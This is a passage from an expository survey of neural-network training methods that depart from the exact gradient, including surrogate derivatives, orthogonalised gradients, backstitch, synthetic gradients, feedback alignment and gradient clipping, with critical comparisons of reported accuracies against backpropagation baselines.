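Horuz and colleagues compared this with two networks that use exact gradients, one with ReLU in both the forward and backward passes and one with B-SiLU in both. The table gives mean test accuracy in percent over five random seeds; the standard deviations are below 0.8.

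| Network and data | ReLU in both passes | B-SiLU in both passes | ReLU forward, B-SiLU backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 73.22 | 76.76 | 86.42 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 75.85 | 78.50 | 88.35 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 43.38 | 48.99 | 56.51 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 43.48 | 48.73 | 64.47 |

The mismatched pair beats both exact ones in every row, and it beats plain ReLU by 21 points in the last row. Horuz and colleagues also found fewer dead units with SUGAR. In the deep layers of VGG-16, a sizeable group of units never fired on any image with plain ReLU, whereas most units fired moderately often with SUGAR.

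They tested more directly whether SUGAR revives dead units, using networks with ten hidden layers of two ReLUs each, which die easily. In earlier work that they cite, 93.6% of such networks with standard initial weights learned nothing about the function |x|. With SUGAR, 15 of 100 failed. But a dead network has almost no gradient, so this result belongs with those for threshold units and is weak evidence about cases where the true gradient is informative.

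### How much of the gain is step size?

The image results are a fairer test, but the baselines are weak. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reports 95.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 trained with the gradient computed on all 50,000 training images at every step. That run used data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Without random augmentation, accuracy still passed 95% with longer training, gradient clipping and explicit penalties added to the loss. Training with the exact gradient can therefore do far better than 73.22%.

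Horuz and colleagues trained every version with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 and no augmentation. The learning rate was effectively constant, because its only cut was scheduled for epoch 100 and training lasted 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 100 on CIFAR-100. Momentum might have helped the baseline. *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning* (2022) reports that momentum significantly improves ResNet-18's test accuracy when augmentation and batch normalisation (which rescales each layer's inputs) are both off, but not when both are on.

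Any method that lengthens the gradient has an advantage at a low learning rate, and SUGAR lengthens it. If each unit's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the weights are random, each layer multiplies the squared length of the gradient by a factor proportional to the mean squared slope. That mean is 0.50 for the ReLU and about 0.85 for B-SiLU. Over the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, the gradient at the first layer becomes about 30 times as long with B-SiLU's slope as with the ReLU's. Van den Berghe and colleagues derive a similar side effect for sigmoid units.

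The other surrogates that Horuz and colleagues tried provide a rough check. All the networks below use ReLU in the forward pass, and the accuracies are for CIFAR-10.

| Derivative in the backward pass | Mean squared slope | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 0.38 | 73.85 | 72.81 |
| GELU | 0.46 | 73.89 | 75.86 |
| Mish | 0.48 | 79.19 | 78.98 |
| ReLU (exact) | 0.50 | 73.22 | 75.85 |
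| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.2 | 0.52 | 73.84 | 76.04 |
| ELU | 0.67 | 83.47 | 85.58 |
| B-SiLU | 0.85 | 86.42 | 88.35 |
| SELU | 1.07 | 81.95 | 86.87 |

The three surrogates that clearly lengthen the gradient give the three best results. Swish shortens it the most and lowers VGG-16's score by three points. Leaky ReLU passes a signal through every dead unit but gains almost nothing, which is hard to explain if reviving units is what matters. Mish doesn't fit the pattern, and neither does the network with B-SiLU in both passes, which has the same slopes as SUGAR but scores about 10 points lower on CIFAR-10. Its different forward pass changes the inputs at which those slopes apply, so this comparison is confounded too. A learning-rate search for each version would show how much of the gain comes from step size, but Horuz and colleagues used identical settings throughout.

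The gain nearly disappeared on two newer networks with stronger training recipes. On CIFAR-100, the convolutional network Conv2NeXt scored 83.85% with the exact ReLU derivative and 83.87% with B-SiLU's. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, B-SiLU's derivative lowered a Swin Transformer's accuracy from 61.25% to 57.15%. A surrogate closer to the ReLU's derivative gave slightly higher accuracy than the exact one on both networks, but the difference was no larger than the spread between seeds.

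Horuz and colleagues think that SUGAR acts as a regulariser, discouraging overfitting, and that augmentation and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, already regularised these two networks enough. Step size could also explain the result. Both networks used the optimiser AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size, so a longer gradient doesn't produce a longer step.

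Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) have since tested SUGAR independently in *Bug or Feature²*, a study of activation functions. The table shows accuracy in percent except in the last row, where lower is better. Every network uses ReLU in the forward pass.

| Network | Exact derivative | B-SiLU derivative |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 92.1 |
| MaxViT-Tiny, ImageNet | 69.6 | 51.5 |
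| Fully connected, no normalisation | 46.6 | 40.8 |
| Fully connected, LayerNorm | 40.9 | 41.0 |
| Fully connected, RMSNorm | 44.7 | 48.6 |
| Language model with 124 million parameters (loss) | 3.290 | 3.291 |

SUGAR is clearly ahead only in the fully connected network with RMSNorm, which rescales a layer's inputs without centring them. Even there, a network trained with the true gradient and a different activation function, SiLU, reached 49.4%. Shvetsov and colleagues attribute SUGAR's weaker results to gradients that stay noisy throughout training.

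Their ResNet-18 experiment comes closest to repeating the original. The learning rate again peaked at 0.001, but they added weight decay and a momentum of 0.9, which can make steps up to ten times longer. ReLU with its exact derivative gained about 20 points over the original baseline, more than SUGAR had gained, and finished 1.7 points ahead of SUGAR. Better training therefore closes the gap on ResNet-18. They did not test VGG-16, where the original gain was largest.

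### When the true gradient mostly enlarges the outputs

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) describes a wrong gradient that trains a better model than the true one. It works because it removes a part of the true gradient that lowers the loss without improving any prediction.

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by dividing each e^z by the sum of them all, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. If the correct class has a logit of 2 and the only other class has a logit of 0, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits lowers the loss to 0.018 without changing the network's answer. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its loss forever by scaling up its logits.

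In a ReLU network with k layers and no bias terms, enlarging all the weights by a factor of c multiplies every logit by c^k. Prieto and colleagues found that once a network had fitted its training data, its updates turned towards the direction that enlarges the weights. In the output layers, the cosine between the updates and that direction reached 0.9.

Rounding eventually removes part of the gradient. At a standard precision of 32 bits, a computer cannot distinguish 1 + e^(−17) from 1, so when the correct logit leads all the others by about 17, the software rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1. The loss and the gradient through that logit then become exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The wrong classes still receive tiny updates, but these are not enough to keep the network improving. When the researchers removed the correct-class gradient from a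 network that was learning to generalise, its progress stopped.

The main task is addition modulo 113, in which a network trains on 40% of all pairs of numbers and is tested on the rest. Networks often fit the training pairs long before they suddenly start to answer new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. With this much data, networks trained without weight decay normally stay at chance on new pairs.

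The method, ⊥Grad ("ortho-grad"), subtracts the part of the gradient that lies along the weight vector w:

g⊥ = ∇f − ((w·∇f)/(w·w)) w.

This is a wrong gradient, but it still leads downhill. If φ is the angle between the true gradient and the weights, then

∇f·g⊥ = ‖∇f‖² − (w·∇f)²/‖w‖² = ‖∇f‖² sin²φ,

which is positive unless the two are parallel. By the descent inequality, a small enough step therefore lowers the stated loss. The inner product also equals ‖g⊥‖², so the range of safe learning rates is the same as for the true gradient, up to 2/L. But the loss falls more slowly. At a cosine of 0.9, sin²φ is 0.19, so a very small step achieves only about a fifth of the reduction. In return, the weights barely grow, because every step is perpendicular to them. In effect, ⊥Grad is steepest descent with the length of the weight vector held fixed.

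With ⊥Grad, a small transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 and reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. Exact gradients can also succeed with a different loss. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly, which prevents the collapse, and networks then generalised after a delay, without regularisation. Weight decay also works, since it pulls the weights back along the direction in which they grow. On addition, though, following ⊥Grad's wrong gradient was faster than using the best of several weight-decay strengths, and the strongest weight decay prevented full generalisation.

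The results are mixed on more realistic tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on images and GPT-2 Small on text. For text, an answer counts as correct if the right word piece is among the model's top five guesses.

| Data | True gradient | ⊥Grad |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.17 ± 0.2 | 87.22 ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.98 ± 0.4 | 62.69 ± 0.1 |
| ImageNet | 69.33 ± 0.04 | 68.95 ± 0.03 |
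| WikiText-103 (text) | 60.48 ± 0.04 | 59.64 ± 0.04 |

The explanation for grokking predicts a benefit only after a network has fitted its training data. GPT-2 was trained on its text just once, so it had little chance to fit it. Until a network fits its data, the size of the logits carries useful information about how confident the network should be. The gain on CIFAR-100 is much larger than the noise. However, the CIFAR-10 baseline is more than 8 points below the accuracy that Geiping and colleagues reached with the same type of network, so a better training recipe might change either result.

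### A worse fit and a lower test error

Backstitch, a method from 2017, gave a smaller gain over a much stronger baseline. Wang, Hadian and colleagues, in *Backstitch*, take two steps on each minibatch. The first goes uphill, by α times the learning rate η. They then recompute the gradient on the same data and step downhill by (1 + α)η. If g is the minibatch gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of the minibatch loss, the combined change is approximately

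−ηg − α(1 + α)η²Hg.

The extra term steepens the descent where the loss curves sharply. Hg is the gradient of ½‖g‖², so the method in effect penalises large minibatch gradients, as ordinary training with finite steps does to a lesser degree. Wang and colleagues suggest, more intuitively, that the uphill step partly removes what the network has already learned from these examples, so they act more like new data.

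With backstitch, the training error on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.00% to 0.32% while the test error fell from 4.35% to 4.01%. On CIFAR-100, the training error rose from 0.46% to 3.58% while the test error fell from 22.15% to 20.18%. These are single runs, and the backstitch models trained for more epochs, although extra epochs did not help the baseline. The speech-recognition results are more extensive. On one set of telephone conversations that Wang and colleagues never used for tuning, the word error rate of their best type of system fell from 16.7% to 14.9%. Backstitch needs two gradients per minibatch, but in speech recognition they got a similar improvement by applying it to every fourth minibatch with a larger α.

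Worse training error with better test error is what we would expect if following the true gradient fits the training set too closely. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2023) found the same trade-off in *How Gradient Estimator Variance and Bias Impact Learning in Neural Networks*. Bias and variance in the gradient can both impair learning on the training data, but some of each can help generalisation. The best amount depends on the size of the network, how sparse its activity is, the length of the gradient and the curvature of the loss.

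*Approximate gradient descent and the brain* (Ghosh, Körding and Richards, 2022), an earlier study with simulated data, found that bias matters more when the gradient is large and less as the network approaches a minimum. Variance matters more in small networks and less when few units are active at once. A bias that helps one network may therefore harm another, as SUGAR did. The effect also depends on which part of the gradient is discarded, not only on how much. ⊥Grad can discard most of the gradient and still help, because the discarded part would only have enlarged the outputs.

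### When backpropagation is not the best estimate

So far the true gradient has been available on each minibatch, and the only noise has come from the choice of examples. In other settings the feedback is also noisy, as when a program receives the wrong reward for a correct action. Backpropagation then differentiates the noisy feedback exactly and carries the noise back to every layer.

A synthetic gradient is a learned prediction, based on a unit's own inputs, of the feedback the unit will receive. Suppose the correct feedback for some input is 1, but each observation adds noise with a variance of 9. Backpropagation from one observation has a mean squared error of 9. A predictor that has averaged 100 earlier observations for the same input has an error of 0.09, if the correct feedback has not changed.

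Zhang, Tang and Koyejo (2026), in *Is Backpropagation Optimal?*, proved when such predictions help. For an estimate averaged over n examples, they split the mean squared error into

(ρ² + ν²)/n + b²,

where ρ² is the variance that a unit's inputs cannot predict, ν² is the variance they can predict, and b is the bias. Backpropagation has b = 0 but keeps all of ρ². An ideal predictor outputs the average feedback given the unit's inputs, which removes unpredictable noise without adding bias.

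The proof assumes that each unit's inputs contain all the information earlier layers hold about its average feedback. If the feedback also has no uncertainty, backpropagation has the lowest error of any estimator that averages samples with the correct mean for each input. Uncertainty can come from noisy rewards, random computation inside the network, or sparse connections that hide part of the network's state from a unit. If any of these affects the gradient, ideal synthetic gradients are never worse than backpropagation for any unit and are better for at least one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found synthetic gradients disappointing because they mostly tested them on clean data in fully connected networks without randomness.

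The advantage can be as large as we like. In one case, a layer computes d binary features and each unit above it needs only k of them. A predictor can pool all the examples that share those k features, even if they differ in the rest, which reduces the error by a factor of 2^(d−k). If there are ten features and each unit needs three, the factor is 128.

An ideal synthetic gradient equals the true gradient on average, so it is not strictly wrong, and it wins by reducing variance. A learned predictor is imperfect and usually biased, so Zhang and colleagues mix its prediction with the backpropagated signal. They prove that mixing in some of the prediction helps if the reduction in variance, divided by n, the number of samples per update, exceeds a bound on the squared bias. Only the variance term shrinks as n grows, so the benefit should be greatest when each update uses few samples.

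Their experiments fit this. In one, a sparse network classified handwritten digits and received a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, but the reward was flipped 40% of the time. The mixture needed fewer samples than backpropagation to train the same network. It also did better in two maze tasks when each update used only 20 or 40 attempts. In a preliminary test, a small language model trained on noisy text reached a lower validation loss with the mixture than with backpropagation. Zhang and colleagues present these results as proofs of concept and note that it is unclear how often real networks satisfy the assumption about each unit's inputs.

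## Does learning with random feedback weights ever beat backpropagation?

Unlike most of the methods so far, feedback alignment sends errors backward through fixed random weights instead of the network's own. At the start of training, its update direction is unrelated to the true gradient in every layer except the last, yet it trains small networks about as well as backpropagation. On large networks it fails badly unless something brings the feedback closer to the true gradient.

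### Why neuroscientists doubt that brains use backpropagation

Suppose a layer multiplies the activities h of its input units by a weight matrix W. The entry in row i and column j sets how strongly unit j affects output i. If output i is too low, the correction to unit j should be proportional to that entry. Adding up the corrections from all outputs gives Wᵀe, where e is the vector of output errors and Wᵀ, the transpose of W, is W with its rows and columns swapped. Backpropagation repeats this multiplication at every layer and also multiplies by the slope of each unit's activation function.

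A computer can use the same weights in both directions, but a chemical synapse transmits in only one, so a brain would need a second set of synapses to carry errors, each matched in strength to a forward synapse. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) notes that chemical signals do travel back along nerve fibres, but far too slowly to carry the errors. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* (Li and Benna, 2024) adds that some connected neurons in the cortex are linked in only one direction, and that the strengths of mutual connections are far from the perfect correlation that backpropagation requires.

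Feedback alignment addresses only one objection to backpropagation as a model of the brain, that its feedback weights must match its forward weights (weight transport). In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) also doubt that brains have an error signal that passes through neurons without changing their activity.

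### How feedback alignment works

Take a network with two layers of weights and no activation functions. It computes h = W₁x and predicts W₂h, so the error is e = y − W₂h. Gradient descent on the squared error makes the changes

ΔW₂ = η e hᵀ and ΔW₁ = η W₂ᵀe xᵀ.

Feedback alignment keeps the rule for W₂ and replaces W₂ᵀ with a fixed random matrix B:

ΔW₁ = η Be xᵀ.

The inner product of backpropagation's feedback signal, W₂ᵀe, and the random signal, Be, is eᵀW₂Be. If this is positive, the two signals are within 90 degrees of each other, and a small enough step along the random one lowers the loss. Lillicrap and colleagues trained a linear network with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs. The angle between the signals started at about 90 degrees and soon shrank, though never to zero, and the loss fell as quickly as with backpropagation.

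In a deeper network, feedback alignment passes the error back one layer at a time, using a different random matrix for each layer. In *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Nøkland (2016) simplified this by sending the output error e directly to every hidden layer l through its own random matrix Bₗ, so the layer receives Bₗe. All the layers can then update at once.

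### Why the forward weights turn towards the random ones

Since B never changes, the angle can shrink only if W₂ moves towards Bᵀ. It does so because W₁ accumulates terms of the form Bexᵀ, and the update to W₂ contains W₁:

ΔW₂ = η e hᵀ = η e xᵀW₁ᵀ.

To measure the effect, let a be the sum of the products of matching entries of W₂ and Bᵀ. One update changes a by η h·(Be). The same update changes ½‖W₁‖², half the sum of the squared entries of W₁, by η h·(Be) plus a term in η² that is negligible for small steps. The difference between the two quantities therefore stays constant:

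a − ½‖W₁‖² = its value at the start.

If all the weights start at zero, a equals ½‖W₁‖² throughout training, so it becomes positive as soon as the first layer's weights change. With a single output, a is W₂B, so when a is positive the feedback is within 90 degrees of the true signal for every example. With several outputs, a is proportional to the average of eᵀW₂Be over errors e in all directions, so the feedback for some errors can still point the wrong way even when a is positive.

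In the smallest possible case, each layer has one weight. Let the input x, the target y and the feedback weight B all equal 1, and start from w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −0.1. The true gradient step would lower w₁, but feedback alignment raises it, so the loss goes up at first. Feedback alignment keeps w₂ − ½w₁² constant at −0.1, so w₂ becomes positive, matching the sign of B, once w₁ passes 0.45. Training ends near w₁ = 1.31 and w₂ = 0.76, whose product is the target, 1. Backpropagation also reaches zero loss, but with both weights close to −1.

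Lillicrap and colleagues showed the same process by freezing one layer while training the other. They trained the first layer, W₁, then W₂, and then W₁ again. Training W₁ worked well only in the last phase, because W₂ had by then moved towards Bᵀ. Nøkland saw a similar delay after training the upper layers of a network above a frozen, random first layer. When he unfroze that layer and trained it with direct feedback, the error rose before falling to zero.

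Alignment is weaker when the starting weights are large. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) reports that two-layer networks align with the random weights only under regularisation. *How and When Random Feedback Works* (2021) describes a proof that very wide networks can reach zero training error without aligning at all. The constant difference may explain this, because a grows only as much as ½‖W₁‖² does, and training barely changes the first layer of a very wide network. The output layer still follows its true gradient, and when there are more hidden units than examples, it can usually fit the data without useful feedback to the first layer.

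When the forward weights are frozen, they cannot come into alignment with the random feedback weights. *LoCA* (2026), which presents a method for adapting a language model while its main weights stay frozen, measured a cosine of about −0.005 between random feedback and the true gradient. The method therefore runs one true backward pass and fits the feedback matrices to the result, which raises the cosine to between 0.3 and 0.5 on the data used for fitting.

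### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

The early results came mainly from tests on small images. Bartunov and colleagues ran the first large test on ImageNet in 2018, tuning each method's settings separately. Their network misclassified 93.08% of test images when trained with feedback alignment and 71.43% when trained with backpropagation. Both error rates are high partly because the network, unlike a convolutional network, did not reuse its weights across the image. An ordinary convolutional network trained with backpropagation had an error rate of 63.93%.

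Later methods closed most of this gap by making the feedback weights resemble the forward ones. Sign-symmetry gives each feedback weight the same sign as the corresponding forward weight, but not the same size. Moskovitz, Litwin-Kumar and Abbott (2018), in *Feedback alignment in deep convolutional networks*, found that this can compete with backpropagation. Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, used two methods that let the feedback weights learn.

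A weight mirror pauses normal training and makes one layer fire at random. The next layer receives Wz, where z is the noise and W is the matrix of forward weights. If the entries of z are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the average of z(Wz)ᵀ is σ²Wᵀ. Feedback synapses that each add up the products of the activities at their two ends therefore learn the transpose without access to the forward weights. Weight decay keeps these sums from growing too large and removes the random starting values.

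The other method, from a 1994 proposal by Kolen and Pollack, gives each forward weight and its corresponding feedback weight the same updates and the same decay. If decay removes a fraction λ of each weight per step, the difference between the two weights shrinks to (1 − λ)ᵗ times its original size after t steps. With λ = 0.001, less than 1% of the difference remains after 5,000 steps.

Akrout and colleagues compared all of these on ImageNet. The table shows test error in percent, with standard errors of at most 0.7.

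| Feedback weights | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transpose (backpropagation) | 30.1 | 22.9 |
| Kolen–Pollack | 29.2 | 23.9 |
| Weight mirror | 30.2 | 23.4 |
| Sign-symmetry | 39.2 | 33.8 |
| Fixed random | 97.4 | 98.9 |

The ranking broadly follows the accuracy of the feedback. In ResNet-50, Kolen–Pollack kept the angle between its feedback signals and the true ones near zero, and the weight mirror kept it below 25 degrees. With fixed random weights, the angle stayed above 80 degrees in most layers. Kolen–Pollack beat backpropagation by 0.9 points on ResNet-18, but that lead is less than twice its standard error, and the method trailed backpropagation on ResNet-50. *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) also found that Kolen–Pollack matched backpropagation on these two networks but fell behind on a modified ResNet-50 and on deeper networks.

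Li and Benna object that both learned methods end with nearly symmetric weights, which brains do not have. Their product feedback alignment sends the error through a fixed random matrix B into an extra group of neurons, then through a learned matrix R. The product RB comes to resemble Wᵀ, though neither matrix does on its own. The update to R is ηh(Be)ᵀ, so the product changes by ηheᵀBᵀB. This is nearly the transpose of the update to W if BᵀB is close to the identity matrix, as it is for random B when the extra group is much larger than the layer sending the error. Weight decay then removes the initial difference, as in Kolen–Pollack. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 reached 68.46% accuracy with this method, or 69.30% when BᵀB was exactly the identity, compared with 69.69% for backpropagation.

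### Why fixed random feedback stalls in deep networks

These methods repair the feedback, but Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, left it fixed and random and asked why alignment stops. To measure how many directions the updates use, they computed the updates' effective rank. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular axes, and its effective rank is e raised to the entropy of those values after they are divided by their sum. Four equal values give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2.

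Boeshertz and colleagues collected 100 gradients while training a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. With backpropagation, the effective rank of these gradients came close to 100. With feedback alignment, it stayed below 20 and ended at 12, because successive updates were nearly parallel. Only the upper layers aligned with their feedback weights. Boeshertz and colleagues argue that with so few directions to explore, the forward weights cannot keep turning towards the random feedback weights.

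Their main remedy is Muon, an optimiser that replaces every nonzero singular value of the averaged update with 1, so that weak directions count as much as strong ones. It raised the accuracy of feedback alignment in this network from 59.5% with AdamW to 69.5%. Batch normalisation, which diversifies the activities that enter each update, had a similar effect. They also did the opposite, keeping only the two or five strongest directions of each update, which ruined feedback alignment but did little harm to backpropagation. This contrast is better evidence for their explanation than the improvements alone.

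The next table shows test accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaged over two seeds after a separate search for each method's settings.

| Setting | Fixed random feedback | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 1.4 | 71.9 |
| Batch normalisation | 37.1 | 76.8 |
| Muon | 25.3 | 70.0 |
| Both | 46.1 | 75.2 |

With a hundred classes, chance accuracy is 1%, so a network that reaches 1.4% has learned almost nothing. The remedies let it learn, but the best result with random feedback is still 30.7 percentage points below the best with backpropagation.

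Muon itself departs from the gradient, and it sometimes helps when the feedback is exact. With backpropagation, it raised the accuracy of AlexNet, a convolutional network, from 74.8% to 85.1% on STL-10, a ten-class image set, but lowered it from 69.9% to 65.2% on CIFAR-100.

### What accuracy and cosine can hide

Researchers usually support a feedback method by reporting its accuracy and the cosine between its signals and the true gradient. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026) show in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* that both can look good even when most of the network has learned nothing useful. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network with two residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. For comparison, they froze the blocks at their random starting values and trained only the parts before and after them.

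| Training of the blocks | Test accuracy | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 60.7% | about 1 |
| None (frozen) | 34.9% | – |
| Feedback alignment | 34.5% | 0.48 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 29.7% | 0.19 |

Training the blocks with feedback alignment was no better than leaving them random, and training them with direct feedback made them harmful. The cosine varied widely between layers. In a network with four blocks, feedback alignment had an average cosine of 0.23, but the block nearest the output had 0.95 and the one nearest the input had 0.01. With direct feedback, the cosine was 0.39 near the input and almost zero near the output.

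The cosine can also become meaningless when the true gradient is very small. Under these feedback rules, a block lowers its own training loss by producing larger outputs in the direction set by the feedback. A final normalisation layer cancels this growth in the forward pass, but the true gradient shrinks by the same factor. With direct feedback, the length of the blocks' summed output grew from about 100 to 100 million, while the true gradient with respect to that sum fell from about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹. The software's cosine function replaces any divisor below 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁸, so the reported number no longer measured an angle.

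The audit shows that a positive average cosine is weak evidence that random feedback has trained the deep layers. It does not prove that random feedback never trains them, because all three methods used the same learning rate, and tuning the rate separately for each might have helped random feedback.

### Direct feedback in 2026

Most recent work on direct feedback no longer uses a fixed random matrix. *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen-Pollack Feedback Alignment* (2026) combines learned direct feedback with predictive coding, in which units first adjust their activities to reduce local prediction errors and the network then updates its weights. Switching off the weight changes from the predictive-coding stage made alignment with the true gradient collapse in every layer.

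Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* that no fixed feedback matrix can be adequate, because the correct feedback depends on the current activities. They attach a small two-layer network to each hidden layer, train it to predict the label from that layer's activities, and use its derivative to carry the output error back. On ImageNet, ResNet-32 reached 61.28% accuracy with this method, compared with 44.20% with fixed direct feedback and 69.22% with backpropagation. ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, reached 66.27%, compared with 0.72% with fixed direct feedback and 73.58% with backpropagation.

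Lin and colleagues also trained these networks partly by ordinary backpropagation. They divided each network into three modules, used exact derivatives within each module, and applied the direct feedback only between modules. Using more modules increases the amount of wrong feedback, and on CIFAR-100, ResNet-32's accuracy fell from 67.98% with full backpropagation to 55.38% with four modules and 50.45% with sixteen.

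### Wins over backpropagation, and their baselines

In the original paper on feedback alignment, Lillicrap and colleagues reported a lower test error on the MNIST digits with random feedback (2.1%) than with backpropagation (2.4%), averaged over 20 runs. They chose the learning rate and initial weights to suit backpropagation, but they also tuned the scale of the random feedback weights, a setting that backpropagation doesn't have. The backpropagation baseline was also weak. Nøkland's network with one hidden layer of 800 units had an error of 1.59% with backpropagation and 1.68% with feedback alignment.

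Nøkland's own results include some wins too. The table shows test error on MNIST in percent, with standard deviations of at most 0.15.

| Hidden layers | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | Direct feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 800, tanh | 1.60 | 1.64 | 1.74 |
| 3 × 800, tanh | 1.75 | 1.66 | 1.70 |
| 4 × 800, tanh | 1.92 | 1.70 | 1.83 |
| 7 × 240, tanh | 2.16 | 2.20 | 2.32 |
| 2 × 800, ReLU | 1.48 | 1.74 | 1.70 |
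| 2 × 800, tanh with dropout | 1.26 | 1.53 | 1.45 |

With three or four tanh layers, random feedback does better than backpropagation. All these versions fitted the training digits almost perfectly, so they differ in how well they generalise, and a wrong gradient could be the cause. But the starting weights also differed, because the tanh networks began at zero with random feedback and at random values with backpropagation. A practitioner would choose one of the two-layer networks anyway, and there backpropagation does better in every row. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, helps backpropagation more than random feedback helps the deeper networks.

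Direct feedback also trained a network with 100 hidden layers to an error of 3.92%, while backpropagation failed to converge. Nøkland attributes that failure to very simple initial weights and notes that backpropagation can train such deep networks when the initial weights are better chosen. Backpropagation was clearly ahead on convolutional networks, with an error of 22.5% on CIFAR-10 against 26.9% for direct feedback.

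Lin and colleagues report that their learned feedback narrowly beat backpropagation in two tests. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it reached 93.49% accuracy against 93.41%, a difference within the spread between runs. With AlexNet on CIFAR-100, it reached 61.74% against 61.25%. Boeshertz and colleagues reached 69.9% with backpropagation on a network also called AlexNet, so a better training recipe would probably erase this second lead.

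Feedback alignment may also improve continual learning, in which a network must learn several tasks in turn without forgetting earlier ones. Boeshertz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Folchini, Arora and Goldt that found this improvement. A network that learns little from a new task will also forget little, so a fair test has to measure both learning and forgetting. The backpropagation baseline should also include the usual protections against forgetting, such as mixing in old examples.

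Claims about robustness to altered inputs should also be tested against backpropagation trained on altered inputs. When Nøkland trained on digits changed to fool the network, the error on ordinary test digits was nearly the same with backpropagation (1.01%) and direct feedback (1.02%). This comparison doesn't measure robustness, because the test digits were not altered.

On noisy analogue hardware, the physical weights differ from those in the software model, so a gradient computed from the model is also wrong. Random feedback could beat that gradient without beating the device's true gradient. Prospective configuration, another proposed learning rule for brains, first lets the network settle into the activity it should have after learning, then adjusts the weights to preserve that activity. The settling takes extra computation for each example, and a comparison with backpropagation has to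 include it.

The clearest advantages of direct feedback are in speed and similarity to brain recordings, rather than accuracy. For ResNet-32, Lin and colleagues estimate that the backward computation takes 0.78 milliseconds per step with their method and 3.45 with backpropagation, if all layers run in parallel. They also trained recurrent networks on a decision task and compared them with recordings from the prefrontal cortex. At high accuracy, the networks trained with direct feedback resembled the recordings more closely than those trained with backpropagation. This is an advantage for modeling the brain, although the evidence comes from one dataset and three runs.

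### Despite being wrong, or because of it?

In the large experiments, accuracy rises when the feedback weights approach the transpose of the forward weights, and it falls when Lin and colleagues replace more of the exact backward pass. This suggests that the error in random feedback is not itself useful, because if it were, correcting it should make the trained network worse. Random feedback works despite the error, to the extent that the forward weights can compensate. Its small leads on MNIST are the results most likely to reflect a benefit from the error itself, but they disappear when it is compared with a better network trained with the true gradient.

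None of these methods has a convincing lead over backpropagation on ImageNet, and fixed random feedback loses there by a wide margin. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) reach a similar conclusion across many kinds of network, finding that the largest successes still come from exact gradients and methods closely derived from them. They add that common accelerators favour the large, dense calculations that backpropagation needs, so its dominance partly reflects the available hardware. Different hardware could make random feedback more efficient to run, but it would not close the accuracy gap after the same number of training steps.

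## Why does clipping gradients help, and when does its bias hurt?

Random feedback has not caught on in large-scale training, but gradient clipping is standard there. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, trace it to Tomas Mikolov, who proposed it in 2012 to stop gradients from exploding in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold c and leaves the others alone:

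clip(g) = min(1, c/‖g‖) g.

With a threshold of c = 1, clipping shortens the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.3, 0.4) unchanged. Normalised gradient descent rescales every gradient g to g/(‖g‖ + β), where β is a small constant. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019) point out in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training* that the two methods are nearly the same. If β equals c and both methods move equally far when the gradient is huge, the normalised step is always at least half as long as the clipped one and never longer. Ratio clipping in reinforcement learning is a different operation, which limits changes in the probability of an action.

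### Clipping examples and clipping batches

If the gradient is exact, clipping changes only the length of the step, not its direction, so a small enough step still lowers the loss. With noisy gradients, clipping also changes the average direction, because it shortens some sampled gradients more than others.

Suppose the gradient for one parameter is −1 for 90% of examples and +19 for the other 10%. The average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 19 = +1.0, so gradient descent lowers the parameter. If we clip each example's gradient to a magnitude of at most 1, the average becomes 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, and gradient descent raises the parameter instead.

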